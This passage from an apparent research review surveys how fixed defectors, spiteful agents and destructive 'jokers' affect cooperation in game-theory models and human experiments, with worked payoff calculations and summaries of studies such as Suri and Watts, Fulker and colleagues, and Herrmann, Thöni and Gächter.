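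Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, derived an exact threshold for a simpler game. Players earn α when their strategies match and 1 − α when they differ, and the rate at which a player adopts a strategy is proportional to its payoff. When α is above one half, so that matching pays better, zealots on one side convert everyone once their share exceeds

(2α + 1 − 2√(2α)) / (2α − 1).

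The threshold is about 10% when α is 0.75 and never rises above about 17%. In this game, unlike in a social dilemma, the two strategies are equally good for the group. The thresholds therefore reflect how strong the pull towards matching can be, but not any advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

When differing has a higher payoff than matching, zealots need a larger share, which reaches one third when α is 0.4. Kitching and colleagues also considered how a group's influence grows with its size. If influence grows less than proportionally, so that small groups have more than their proportional share, no share of zealots can eliminate the other strategy. A small group of cooperators could then survive among any number of defectors. Kitching and colleagues cite experiments on social influence that found this pattern, but also a study of language change that found the opposite.

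Some games have no tipping point. In the volunteer's dilemma from the 2023 study, cooperating and defecting have equal payoffs when half the population cooperates. If 20% are fixed defectors, self-interested players do best when 62.5% of them cooperate, which keeps the overall rate at 50%. They can compensate this way until fixed defectors make up half the population. Cardillo and Masuda found the reverse effect in this type of game. Under strong selection, ordinary players cooperated less as cooperating zealots became more numerous.

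Results for the prisoner's dilemma are less clear-cut. With the same copying rule as in the stag hunt, Cardillo and Masuda found no tipping point in populations where everyone meets everyone. They did find one under replicator dynamics, at 0.3 zealots per ordinary player, so a result for one copying rule is weak evidence about another. They found another tipping point when zealots exceeded 25% of a network with a few highly connected players.

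According to *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013), if all the zealots play the same strategy, everyone else eventually adopts it, even if there is only one zealot. By this reasoning, a single fixed defector is enough to end cooperation in any finite population of copiers, if they copy for long enough and never try a strategy on their own. When the benefits of cooperation are large, this could take far longer than any experiment.

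Learners that respond to their own rewards can behave very differently from players that copy others at random, regardless of payoffs. Random copiers would, on average, cooperate and defect in the same ratio as the zealots do. The 2024 population with a utilitarian majority has ten reliable cooperators and two agents that closely resemble fixed defectors, so a random copier would cooperate about 83% of the time. The selfish learner in that population cooperated only about 10% of the time.

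### Why groups are more fragile than pairs

In pairwise games, a tit-for-tat player can defect against a defector and still cooperate with everyone else, but in a public goods game, withholding a contribution to punish a defector also punishes the cooperators.

Suppose 10% of a large population are fixed defectors and groups form at random. The chance that a group of *n* contains none is 0.9ⁿ. If everyone else contributes only when nobody defects, this is also the share of groups in which cooperation can last. More tolerant players would keep contributing in more groups:

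| Group size | No defectors | At most one defector | At most 20% defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

Large groups are fragile if players tolerate only a fixed number of defectors, because the expected number rises with group size. If players instead tolerate a fixed proportion, large groups are safer as long as that proportion is above the population average. When that average is 10%, nearly all groups of 64 have close to 10% defectors, so a small change in the average or in players' tolerance could affect almost all of them at once. Groups of five vary more, so cooperation would disappear from a few groups at a time.

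Pilot experiments for *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* found a similar difference between smaller groups. Most groups of five people contained no defector, while groups of ten nearly always contained some. Chance doesn't fully explain this, because if more than half of groups of five have no defectors, more than a quarter of groups of ten should have none. People may also have been more willing to defect in the larger groups.

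### Q-learners among conditional cooperators

In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025) mixed Q-learners with players who follow a fixed rule. They placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Players scored 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who exploited a cooperator scored 1.1 and the cooperator scored −0.1, so the temptation to defect was small. The Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 1%. Each simulation ran for at least a million rounds before the researchers took measurements.

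The rule-followers cooperated only if enough of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. When all players started at random, each had a 31% chance of having at least three cooperative neighbours and a 6% chance of having four. Rule-followers that required all four therefore behaved much like fixed defectors from the second round on.

Without rule-followers, the Q-learners cooperated about 47% of the time. When each player was permanently either a learner or a rule-follower, the effect depended on how many cooperative neighbours the rule required:

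- With a requirement of two or fewer, cooperation rose steadily as rule-followers became more common.
- With a requirement of three, it peaked when they were about 30% of the population and then declined. The Q-learners cooperated more when this was enough to make the rule-followers cooperate too, and gave up when there were too many of them to satisfy.
- With a requirement of four, cooperation declined throughout.

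The changes became abrupt when every player used both methods, following the rule with some probability in each round and its own Q-values otherwise. With a requirement of three, cooperation dropped from 75% to 25% when that probability reached about 33%, and it disappeared at about 41%. With a requirement of four, cooperation collapsed at about 13%.

The same rule can thus produce either a gradual decline or a tipping point. One likely reason is that permanent rule-followers affect some neighbourhoods more than others, so groups of Q-learners elsewhere can keep cooperating. When everyone follows the rule some of the time, all players face similar conditions and tend to stop cooperating at about the same time. Anti-social learners are permanent members of a population, so the gradual case is the closer comparison. Unlike fixed defectors, however, strict rule-followers can return to cooperation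 if all their neighbours cooperate.

### Planted defectors among people

Experiments with people have tested whether others follow a defector who never changes. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) recruited participants online for games on a network with 24 positions. Each player had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players each received 10 points, chose how many to contribute to a fund shared with their neighbours, and then saw what each neighbour had contributed.

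In 17 of the games, a computer played four positions and always contributed nothing. In another 13, it always contributed all 10 points. Suri and Watts did not tell participants that some players might be programmed. In four of the five network layouts, every human had exactly one programmed neighbour. In all five layouts, the 20 humans contributed less than usual when the programmed players gave nothing and more when they gave everything. Participants responded to bad examples about as much as to good ones.

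Suri and Watts then tested whether influence spreads beyond direct neighbours. In 20 more games, they placed four unconditional cooperators close together, so that some participants were two steps away from them. These participants contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games, so the cooperators' positive effect did not spread that far. Suri and Watts did not test this with defectors. If the effect of defectors also stops at direct neighbours, the harm would grow with the number of people who meet a defector, without the chain reaction that a tipping point requires.

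Kerr, Rumble and colleagues (2009), in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, cite evidence that a few uncooperative group members influence others more than the same number of cooperative ones. *The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* reports two studies, with 96 and 84 participants. A single uncooperative member reduced cooperation among both self-interested and pro-social people. In the first study, the researchers varied what participants learned about this member's contributions while controlling for the group's total, so people were reacting to the defector's behaviour and not only to the smaller fund.

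This may explain why *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found hardly any effect from placing a programmed player in human groups for a ten-round public goods game. The program contributed nothing, contributed unconditionally, or adjusted to what the others did. Average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40, whichever program was present. Participants saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not identify a free-rider. Suri and Watts's participants could see each neighbour's contributions and did react. Hiding individual behaviour might therefore limit the spread of defection, but it would also prevent people from responding selectively to a defector.

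*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* paired people with programmed partners. The odds that a participant cooperated were 44% lower with a constant defector than with a partner that moved at random, and the gap widened over time. If half of participants cooperated with the random partner, about 36% would cooperate with the defector. With a tit-for-tat partner, the odds were about two and a half times those with the random partner.

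Experiments with people suggest that cooperation declines gradually as defectors are added, though few of these experiments could have detected a tipping point. Suri and Watts always used four programmed players, or 17% of the population, so their results can't show what happens at 10% or 40%. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) varied whether a participant's partners mostly cooperated or mostly defected. When partners could not punish them, participants cooperated about as often as their partners did. If people match the behaviour around them this closely, each additional defector should reduce cooperation a little.

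Kerr and colleagues varied the number of likely defectors and found that the threat of exclusion offset the influence of a few, but not of large numbers such as a majority. The threat may also have worked better in smaller groups. This is some evidence that a safeguard can fail when there are too many defectors, but it does not identify a critical share of defectors at which cooperation suddenly collapses.

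## How spite arises and spreads

In the experiments with moral rewards, the designers decided which agents would be hostile. Harmful behaviour can also arise without a designer, as individuals learn, copy one another or reproduce. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is easy to explain this way because the defector gains a point. Spite is harder to explain because it lowers the actor's payoff as well as the victim's, so any process that favours high payoffs should remove it.

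### Why costly harm should die out

Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, study the puzzle with a game called the Prisoner's Delight. Two players meet, and each can pay a cost *c* to take a benefit *h* away from the other. Spiteful players always pay and Social players never do. The cost and the harm add up to 1. With *c* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.8, a player earns:

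| | Social partner | Spiteful partner |
|---|---|---|
| Social player | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spiteful player | 0.8 | 0 |

Being Spiteful lowers a player's payoff by 0.2, whoever the partner is. In a large population that mixes at random, Spiteful players therefore earn less than Social ones and disappear.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton found in 1970 that harm can still evolve if actors target individuals less related to them than the average member of the population is. The same logic applies without relatedness whenever players meet unlike types more often than they would by chance. Suppose each player meets someone of the other type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Spiteful players then attack Social players more often than they would under random matching. The average payoff of Spiteful players minus that of Social players is *rh* − *c*, so spite spreads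 when *r* exceeds *c*/*h*, which is 0.25 in this example.

Visible markers or spatial structure can produce such meetings. Even so, *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes known examples of this kind of spite as extraordinarily rare. One reason is that biologists find it hard to rule out a later benefit to the actor.

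A small population has the same effect because players cannot meet themselves. If one of *N* players is Spiteful, it meets only Social players and averages *h*. Each Social player meets the Spiteful one in one of every *N* − 1 games and averages 1 − *h*/(*N* − 1). The Spiteful player does better when *N* − 1 is less than *h*/*c*, which here means fewer than five players. In a population of four, it averages 0.80 and the others 0.73. In a population of 11, it still averages 0.80, but the others average 0.92.

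The Spiteful player in the group of four would have earned 1 per game by being Social. It gets a higher payoff than the others only because it lowers their payoffs by more than its own.

### Payoff differences instead of payoffs

Morgan and Steiglitz made this relative advantage the basis of a new replicator equation in 2003, as Karev describes. In their version, a type grows when it earns more than the opponents it meets, not when it earns more than the population average:

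dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ − gⱼᵢ) xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the share of type *i* in the population, and gᵢⱼ is the payoff of type *i* against type *j*. Two players of the same type always tie, so only meetings between different types affect growth.

In the 2024 prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who earns 0. If *x* is the share of cooperators, the two equations give:

- Standard: dx/dt = −x(1 − x)
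- Spiteful: dx/dt = −4x(1 − x)

Cooperation disappears four times as fast under the spiteful equation, but it would have disappeared anyway. The Prisoner's Delight is more revealing. A Spiteful player earns 0.8 against a Social player, who earns 0.2, a difference of 0.6. If *y* is the share of Spiteful players, the equations become:

- Standard: dy/dt = −0.2y(1 − y)
- Spiteful: dy/dt = +0.6y(1 − y)

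The direction of change is now reversed. Spiteful players take over, and everyone's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

In intermediate cases, a player subtracts only a fraction *b* of its opponent's payoff, where *b* is the degree of spite. Spiteful players then have an advantage of *bh* − *c*, so spite spreads when *b* exceeds *c*/*h*, the same threshold as for meeting unlike types.

Small groups fit the same formula. Karev describes a model by Hilbe in which a large population interacts and reproduces in random groups of *N*. Hilbe's equation implies that grouping is equivalent to a degree of spite, *b*, of 1/(*N* − 1). In groups of two, *b* is 1, and the population changes as Morgan and Steiglitz's equation predicts, but at half the speed. As groups grow, *b* approaches zero and Hilbe's equation approaches the standard one.

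Selection can also act on the degree of spite. Karev let populations with different degrees of spite compete in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and selection favoured the one without spite. In this model, a player's growth depends on its payoff after the subtraction for spite. Because none of the payoffs were negative, spiteful players had less left and grew more slowly.

### A network in which spite takes over

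These models fix in advance how often different types meet. Fulker and colleagues instead let agents learn whom to meet. Their main simulations had 50 agents, half of them Spiteful at the start, and ran for a million rounds. Each round had three steps:

- Every agent visited one other agent and the two played the Prisoner's Delight. Each agent kept a weight for every possible partner and was more likely to visit those with higher weights.
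- The visitor added its payoff to the weight of the agent it had visited. All weights then shrank by 1%, so agents gradually forgot old partners.
- Each agent had a 1% chance of considering a change of strategy. It looked at another agent, usually one it met often, and copied that agent's strategy if it had earned more per game in that round.

As in the 2024 experiment, agents could not turn visitors away.

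Both types earn more from Social partners, so all agents learned to visit them. The Social agents became a core that everyone visited, while the Spiteful agents stayed at the edge and received few visits. Spiteful agents therefore played mostly against Social ones, while Social agents played against both types. When the harm was large enough relative to the cost, Spiteful agents earned more per game than Social agents. Social agents copied them until no Social agents were left, and the network drifted back towards random mixing.

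Every population ended up either entirely Social or entirely Spiteful, apart from occasional random changes. Spite could spread from a single Spiteful agent to the whole population.

Fulker and colleagues explain the first step with a simpler model, in which each agent visits one Social agent per round and copies only agents it has just played. The table shows the expected results for one Spiteful agent in a large population when *h* is 0.8.

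| Agent | Games per round | Average per game | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Spiteful agent | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The Social agent it visits | 3 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| Other Social agents | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The victim earns less per game than its attacker, so it may copy the attacker, but the attacker has no reason to copy the victim. On average, spite can start to spread when 3*h* − *c* > 2. Since the harm and the cost add to 1, the harm must be more than three times the cost. The condition becomes easier to meet as Spiteful agents become more common and Social agents receive more harmful visits. When the two types are equally numerous, the harm needs to be only about twice the cost.

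At first, the Spiteful agent earns less per game than almost everyone else, but spite begins to spread because the victim compares itself with its attacker and not with the whole population. By calculation, once more than about 40% of agents are Spiteful, they earn more per game on average than Social agents.

This may explain why spite did not depend entirely on local copying. Fulker and colleagues also tested a rule modelled on biological reproduction, under which strategies spread in proportion to their success. Spite still took over in many runs, though less reliably.

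The classical condition fails to predict the spread of spite. When spite begins to invade in the simple model, agents on average meet their own type slightly more often than they would by chance, because Social agents seek one another out. Spiteful agents, however, meet almost nobody of their own type.

Two other changes prevented spite from taking over. When agents copied those with the highest total payoff instead of the highest average, spite always died out because, as the table shows, the victim's total is almost three times its attacker's. Spite also failed when weights shrank by only 0.1% per round. Agents were then slow to stop visiting partners who had turned Spiteful, so the Spiteful agents could not separate from one another.

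The agents in this model use their own payoffs only to learn whom to visit, and they acquire their behaviour by copying. An agent that learned how to act from its own payoffs would find that being Social earns 0.2 more with any partner and attracts more visitors. A selfish Q-learner should therefore not become Spiteful here, even among Spiteful agents.

### When selection favours concern for others

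McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) reach a seemingly opposite result in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. They had learning rules compete and found that selfish learning often loses to a rule that takes the partner's payoff into account.

The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. Each player has one probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A selfish learner tries a small random change to these probabilities and keeps the change if its own payoff rises.

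McAvoy and colleagues call the alternative fairness-mediated team learning. A team learner judges each change by one of two aims: raising the pair's total payoff or reducing the gap between the two payoffs. The larger the gap, the less often it aims for a higher total. It does so about 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and about 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3.

When two selfish learners met, about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating and the overwhelming majority ended up defecting. If one of the two was a team learner, most pairs cooperated. The change works as follows:

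1. Both players defect, so their payoffs are equal and the team learner tries to raise the total.
2. It begins to cooperate occasionally, at a cost to itself.
3. Its partner earns more, so the team learner turns to reducing the gap and makes its cooperation depend on what the partner does.
4. Cooperation becomes the selfish partner's best response, and the partner learns to cooperate too.

A learner needs to care about both the total payoff and fairness. One that cared only about the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. One that cared only about fairness tended to reach equal but low payoffs.

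McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete under the standard replicator equation. Selfish learning won when players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, because team learners accepted lower payoffs early on and had not yet benefited from doing so. With somewhat more chances, the winner depended on which rule was more common at the start. After about 60 chances, team learning took over even when it started with 0.1% of the population.

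Selfish learners went extinct although they never earned less than the team learners they were paired with. Suppose, for illustration, that the average payoffs are:

| | Partner is a team learner | Partner is a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Team learner | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Selfish learner | 0.95 | 0.10 |

When a selfish learner is paired with a team learner, the selfish learner earns 0.05 more. But a team learner earns more than a selfish learner would against either kind of partner, so team learners have the higher average payoff in any mixture. Team learning therefore takes over under the standard equation, while selfish learning takes over under Morgan and Steiglitz's equation, which counts only the 0.05 difference in mixed pairs.

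The two studies differ partly because they measure success in different ways. McAvoy and colleagues compare each type's average payoff across the whole population, so making a partner worse off brings no advantage. In the main model of Fulker and colleagues, agents compare themselves with those they often meet, so harming a partner can make the attacker look successful.

A team learner also stays with the same partner and can reward it for cooperating, whereas social agents in the network can stop visiting an attacker but cannot retaliate or keep it away. Spiteful agents might lose their advantage if social agents could do either, though Fulker and colleagues did not test this.

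McAvoy and colleagues included no spiteful learning rule, so their result does not directly show that selection would remove one. In a large population with random pairing, a rule that sacrifices its own payoff to lower its partner's should lose, unless the harm makes the partner behave better later. Concern for others does not always win either, since selfish learning can persist in some games where two selfish learners already reach the highest possible total payoff.

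Even a concern for fairness can lead people to harm others at their own expense. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. Of the two most extreme programs, one was generous and the other took most of the benefit of cooperation for itself. Against either one, a participant who cooperated more gained a third of a cent for every cent the program gained.

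Participants cooperated 31% of the time in the first three rounds, whether they faced the generous program or the exploitative one. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the exploitative one. They could have earned more by cooperating with either. Those who refused to cooperate with the exploitative program gave up a third of a cent for each cent they denied it, which counts as spite judged by payoffs alone. Their motive was probably fairness, since the difference in cooperation between the two programs disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing against a computer.

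### Spite towards outsiders

*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) describes another way for spite to spread, one that doesn't depend on partner choice or a tendency to meet unlike types. The model uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

Each player takes both roles and has a fixed offer and a fixed minimum demand, each either 0.1 or 0.5 of the sum. Patra and colleagues call players spiteful if they offer 0.1 but demand 0.5. Some players are also prejudiced, meaning they make better offers to other prejudiced players and accept less from them, but treat unprejudiced players worse. The strength of prejudice is the amount by which they adjust their offers and demands.

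In simulations with 100 players and strong selection, there was very little spite when prejudice was below 0.2. Above that level, about half the population was spiteful. The jump comes from how spiteful players with prejudice treat one another:

- At a prejudice of 0.15, they offer each other 0.25 but demand 0.35, so they reject every offer and earn nothing.
- At a prejudice of 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25, so they accept every offer and earn 1 each across the two roles.

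Prejudiced spiteful players reject low offers from outsiders and make offers that some outsiders reject. When one plays with an unprejudiced fair player, who offers and demands 0.5, each earns 0.5, whereas two unprejudiced fair players would earn 1 each.

The label "spiteful" exaggerates the harm. Nearly everyone was prejudiced in the simulations where spite became common, so most spiteful players met others whose offers they accepted. They treated each other much less harshly than their basic offers and demands suggest.

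Patra and colleagues report that hostility to outsiders without favouritism towards insiders produced no sharp rise in spite, but do not present those results. If this is correct, spite spreads in their model because spiteful players also cooperate with one another. In Fulker and colleagues' network, by contrast, Spiteful agents avoid one another.

### Does harmful behaviour spread among people?

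Most experiments on the spread of anti-social behaviour study defection, which usually benefits the defector. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) analysed online games with about 20 people per group. In each round, participants could either pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100 points, or pay nothing and give nothing. They had to treat all their neighbours alike.

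The groups differed in how much control people had over their connections. Some networks were fixed. In others, 10% or 30% of pairs were selected after each round, and one member of each pair could form or break their link.

Defection spread in all three kinds of network. Across all networks, a cooperator's odds of defecting in the next round were about 32% higher when the share of defectors among neighbours was ten percentage points higher. The same increase in the share of cooperators raised a defector's odds of switching to cooperation by only about 13%.

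In the networks that changed fastest, cooperation did not clearly spread from neighbour to neighbour until round five. At first, many defectors switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, probably because they wanted to attract new partners. Once new links became rarer, they responded more to the neighbours they had.

Jordan and colleagues suggest that defection kept spreading because people retaliate when others treat them badly. A participant could cut ties with a defector only if their pair happened to be selected for a change. Defecting in return was quicker, but it also hurt any cooperative neighbours.

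This differs from spite because a participant who defected saved points. It also differs from the copying in Fulker and colleagues' model because participants never saw what their neighbours earned. In earlier fixed-network experiments where participants could see their neighbours' payoffs, defection spread but cooperation did not. Defectors earned more in those games, so seeing the payoffs may have discouraged people from copying cooperators.

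In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) more directly measured the willingness to harm others. Forty-eight students each took part in 16 three-bidder auctions. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. The losing bidders could then buy an identical item at a fixed price.

The students made an initial bid, learned the highest initial bid, and then made a final one. A student who didn't want to win could raise the winner's price by bidding just below the leader. This cost the student nothing, and the winner couldn't detect it.

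Students had the opportunity to cause harm in 383 of 768 cases. Nearly 70% of their choices caused either no harm or the greatest possible harm. Of the 45 students who had the opportunity, five always did as much harm as they could and six never did any. The amount of money at stake for the winner made no clear difference.

Kimbrough and Reiss classified 73% of these students as consistent because the level of harm they chose showed no significant trend over the auctions. This is weak evidence of a stable trait, since each student had only eight or nine opportunities on average and a moderate trend could go unnoticed. Ten of the 12 inconsistent students became more harmful over time. They may have learned that this was safe, but they could not have been taking revenge on a particular attacker, because no bidder knew whether another had harmed them.

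Far fewer people caused harm when they had to give up points to do it. Watson and colleagues let 346 online participants earn points, then gave them a chance to change another person's score. Each point a participant gave up could raise or lower the other score by three, up to a change of 30 points. The participants did not know that the other person was fictitious.

About 66% raised the score, 25% left it unchanged and only 8%, or 29 people, lowered it. The true share of spiteful participants may be smaller. Only 16 of those 29 later answered a question about what they had done, and seven of the 16 answered incorrectly. Those seven may have misunderstood the task or been unwilling to admit causing harm.

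Watson and colleagues had expected 10% to 40% of participants to be spiteful, based on earlier experiments. Many of those experiments offered no way to help the other person, and in some, harm was free. The auctions had both features, and they also made participants rivals and hid the harm from its victims. Any of these differences could explain why spite was more common in the auctions.

Before deciding, most participants in the online experiment read that either the majority of earlier participants or the highest scorer had been generous, neutral or spiteful. This information was also made up. On a scale from −10 (the most harmful choice) to +10 (the most generous), people who read about spite chose about 1.25 points lower than those who read about generosity, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 2.35. But those who read about spite were still generous on average, and there was little sign that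 it made many of them spiteful.

Whether the example came from the majority or from the highest scorer made no clear difference. This result is only weak evidence against the idea that people copy spite from those who do well, because the top scorer had earned their points in an earlier part of the game and participants had no evidence that spite raised scores. In other experiments that Watson and colleagues review, people who could see what others earned tended to copy the high earners and became less generous.

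## Agents that can destroy payoffs

A defector in the prisoner's dilemma withholds points that its partner could have had. Other agents can destroy points that people already hold, for example by sabotaging a common project, fining those who contribute to it or clogging shared roads. This can raise or lower cooperation, depending largely on whom it hurts. Harm that falls equally on cooperators and defectors doesn't change the incentive to cooperate, while harm aimed at one group makes the other group's choice more attractive.

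### Jokers in the public goods game

Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, added a purely destructive strategy to the public goods game. Groups of *n* players form at random from a large population. A cooperator pays 1 to add *r* points to a pot, which the group's cooperators and defectors share equally. A defector takes its share without paying. A joker takes no share and removes *d* points from the pot. In a group with *m* cooperators and *j* jokers, the payoffs are:

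- Defector: (rm − dj) / (n − j)
- Cooperator: the same amount minus 1
- Joker: always 0

If the jokers remove more than the cooperators add, the cooperators and defectors share a loss.

Players tend to copy those who earn more, so a type spreads when a rare newcomer of that type earns more than the residents. The table shows the three cases that matter when *n* is 5 and *r* is 3.

| Residents | Newcomer | Residents earn | Newcomer earns | Newcomer spreads |
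|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 2 | 2.4 | Always |
| Defectors | Joker | Slightly less than 0 | 0 | Whenever *d* is above 0 |
| Jokers | Cooperator | 0 | 2 − 4*d* | Only if *d* is below 0.5 |

The last case decides the outcome. A lone cooperator among four jokers has nobody to share its pot with, so it receives all 3 points, pays 1 and bears the damage of all four jokers. In general, cooperators can invade a population of jokers when

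r > 1 + d(n − 1).

At a damage of 0.4, the right-hand side is 2.6, which is below 3, so the cooperator earns 0.4 and spreads. Defectors then invade the cooperators, jokers invade the defectors, and the cycle begins again. At a damage of 0.6, the right-hand side is 3.4, so the cooperator would lose 0.4. Defectors still replace cooperators and jokers still replace defectors, but nothing can replace the jokers, so they take over permanently.

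Jokers that do no damage would not produce the cycle either. When *d* is 0, a joker is just a player who stays out, and in a population of defectors it earns the same as a defector. Without the harm, jokers have no advantage that would let them displace the defectors, and in a large population the cooperators die out.

Random changes of strategy, which biologists call mutations, also affect the cycle. Without them, the population spends longer and longer close to each pure state. With rare mutations, it settles into a cycle of fixed size, whatever mixture it started from. At mutation rates above roughly 1%, it settles into a steady mixture of the three types instead. In *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents* (2016), which uses the same payoffs, the cycles become larger and slower as the damage and the mutation rate move away from the values at which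 cycling begins.

### Whether the cycle makes a population better off

Arenas and colleagues studied how common each type becomes, and a burst of cooperators need not mean a higher average payoff. The average payoff follows from their model. Each cooperator adds *r* − 1 points to the group's total, and each joker removes *d* points unless its whole group consists of jokers. If cooperators make up a share *x* of the population and jokers a share *z*, the average payoff per player is

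(r − 1)x − d(z − zⁿ).

With *r* at 3, a population of only cooperators has an average payoff of 2. A population of only defectors averages 0, and so does one of only jokers, because the jokers have nobody to harm. Mixtures can average less than 0. With a damage of 0.4, a population that is half defectors and half jokers averages −0.19. The long-run average therefore depends on how much time the population spends in each state.

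Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, provide those times for finite populations. They simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 players with *n* at 5, *r* at 3 and *d* at 0.4, and tried three ways of updating strategies:

- Under unconditional imitation, a player compares itself with a random other player and copies that player if it earned more.
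- Under proportional update, the probability of copying rises with the difference in payoffs.
- In a Moran process, strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, but strategies with low payoffs also have a chance.

The cycle appeared under all three rules when mutations were rare. Under unconditional imitation, the population spent a third of its time in each pure state, which gives an average payoff of about 2/3. A population of only cooperators and defectors ends up defecting and averages about 0. By this measure, jokers make the population better off, though it still earns only a third of what permanent cooperation would bring.

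Proportional update gives the same shares when mutations are extremely rare, but defectors have the advantage when mutations are somewhat more frequent. A single joker in a population of 100 defectors lowers each defector's payoff by only 0.004 points on average, a difference so small that players are slow to copy the joker. High mutation rates favour defectors under all three rules.

Cooperation was most common in the Moran process, where populations were cooperative almost half of the time when payoffs had only a weak influence on reproduction. Not all of this cooperation was due to jokers. In a population of 100 without jokers, the same process would produce cooperation about 45% of the time at the weak end of the selection range that Requejo and colleagues highlight, because chance matters more than payoffs there. At the strong end, the figure would be only about 11%. The effect of jokers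 is therefore clearer when selection is stronger, although the share of time spent cooperating then falls towards a quarter.

### Destroyers whose number is fixed

Players in this model become jokers when defectors make a loss, because a joker's payoff is 0, and stop being jokers when cooperators earn more than 0. An anti-utilitarian learning agent is instead rewarded for a low collective payoff, so it would always choose the joker's move, which removes points, over defecting, which only fails to add any. The number of such agents stays the same, so they cannot take part in the cycle.

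They could still affect what selfish agents do. Suppose a fixed share *z* of a large population are jokers and everyone else chooses between cooperating and defecting. Damage lowers both payoffs equally, so it does not affect the choice. What matters is how many players share the pot. A cooperator gets back 3 divided by the number of sharers, so contributing pays for itself when there are only one or two. On average, cooperating is better than defecting when

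(r/n)(1 − zⁿ)/(1 − z) > 1.

For *n* = 5 and *r* = 3, this holds when jokers make up more than about 41% of the population. The next table shows the results for a damage of 0.4.

| Fixed share of jokers | Better choice for a selfish agent | Average payoff of selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Defect | 0 |
| 20% | Defect | −0.10 |
| 40% | Defect | −0.26 |
| 50% | Cooperate | 1.63 |
| 70% | Cooperate | 1.29 |

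Permanent destroyers, called jokers, would make cooperation worthwhile if they made up a large enough share of the population, but a small minority would only make things worse. The threshold share does not depend on how much damage jokers do. At a damage of 0.6, a population whose members copy high earners ends up with only jokers, but selfish agents in a population with a fixed 50% of jokers should still cooperate and would earn 1.44 each.

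This prediction depends on an unusual feature of the game: jokers take no share of the pot. If they did, every group would have five sharers and each contribution would return only 3/5 of a point to the player who made it, so defecting would always be better. Destructive agents that collect a share are therefore unlikely to encourage cooperation in this way. Selfish agents might also be slow to discover the benefit of cooperating, since it is only 0.16 points per game when half the population are jokers.

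*Cipolla's game* (Kuperman, Bárcenas and Kuperman, 2019) treats destructive players as a source of damage instead of a possible remedy. The idea comes from Carlo Cipolla's essay on human stupidity, in which stupid people are the most dangerous type because they reduce the wealth of the whole population. The paper adds this type to a game played on a grid, where players imitate one another, to measure how much damage they cause.

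### Punishing people who contribute

Jokers harm everyone who takes part, but in experiments with people the harm is usually more selective. Many public goods experiments let participants pay to reduce one another's earnings, on the assumption that they will use this to punish free-riders. Some participants also punish people who contributed as much as they did or more, which economists call antisocial punishment. The term describes the act and does not imply a general wish to harm others, since the punisher may want revenge or simply dislike the rules.

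Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Participants played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round:

- Each member received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a group project. Every contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, including the one who gave it.
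- Members saw what the others had contributed.
- In the version with punishment, each member could then assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. A point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

Participants did not learn who had punished them. They also played ten rounds without punishment.

Each member earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. But a contributor got back only 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, so a member who gave nothing instead of 20 tokens came out 12 ahead. Each deduction point removed three tokens, so free-riders had to receive at least four more points than full contributors to lose this advantage within a single round. Each point assigned to a contributor cancels the effect of one assigned to a free-rider, so punishing both groups equally would leave the incentive to free-ride unchanged.

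The incentive can be strong. In Boston, participants spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing someone who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had. If three full contributors each punished a free-rider this much, the free-rider would lose about 25 tokens, twice the amount saved by not contributing.

People in all 16 cities punished free-riders, with only slight differences in harshness. Antisocial punishment varied much more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, people who had given at least as much as their punisher were punished as harshly as those who had given less.

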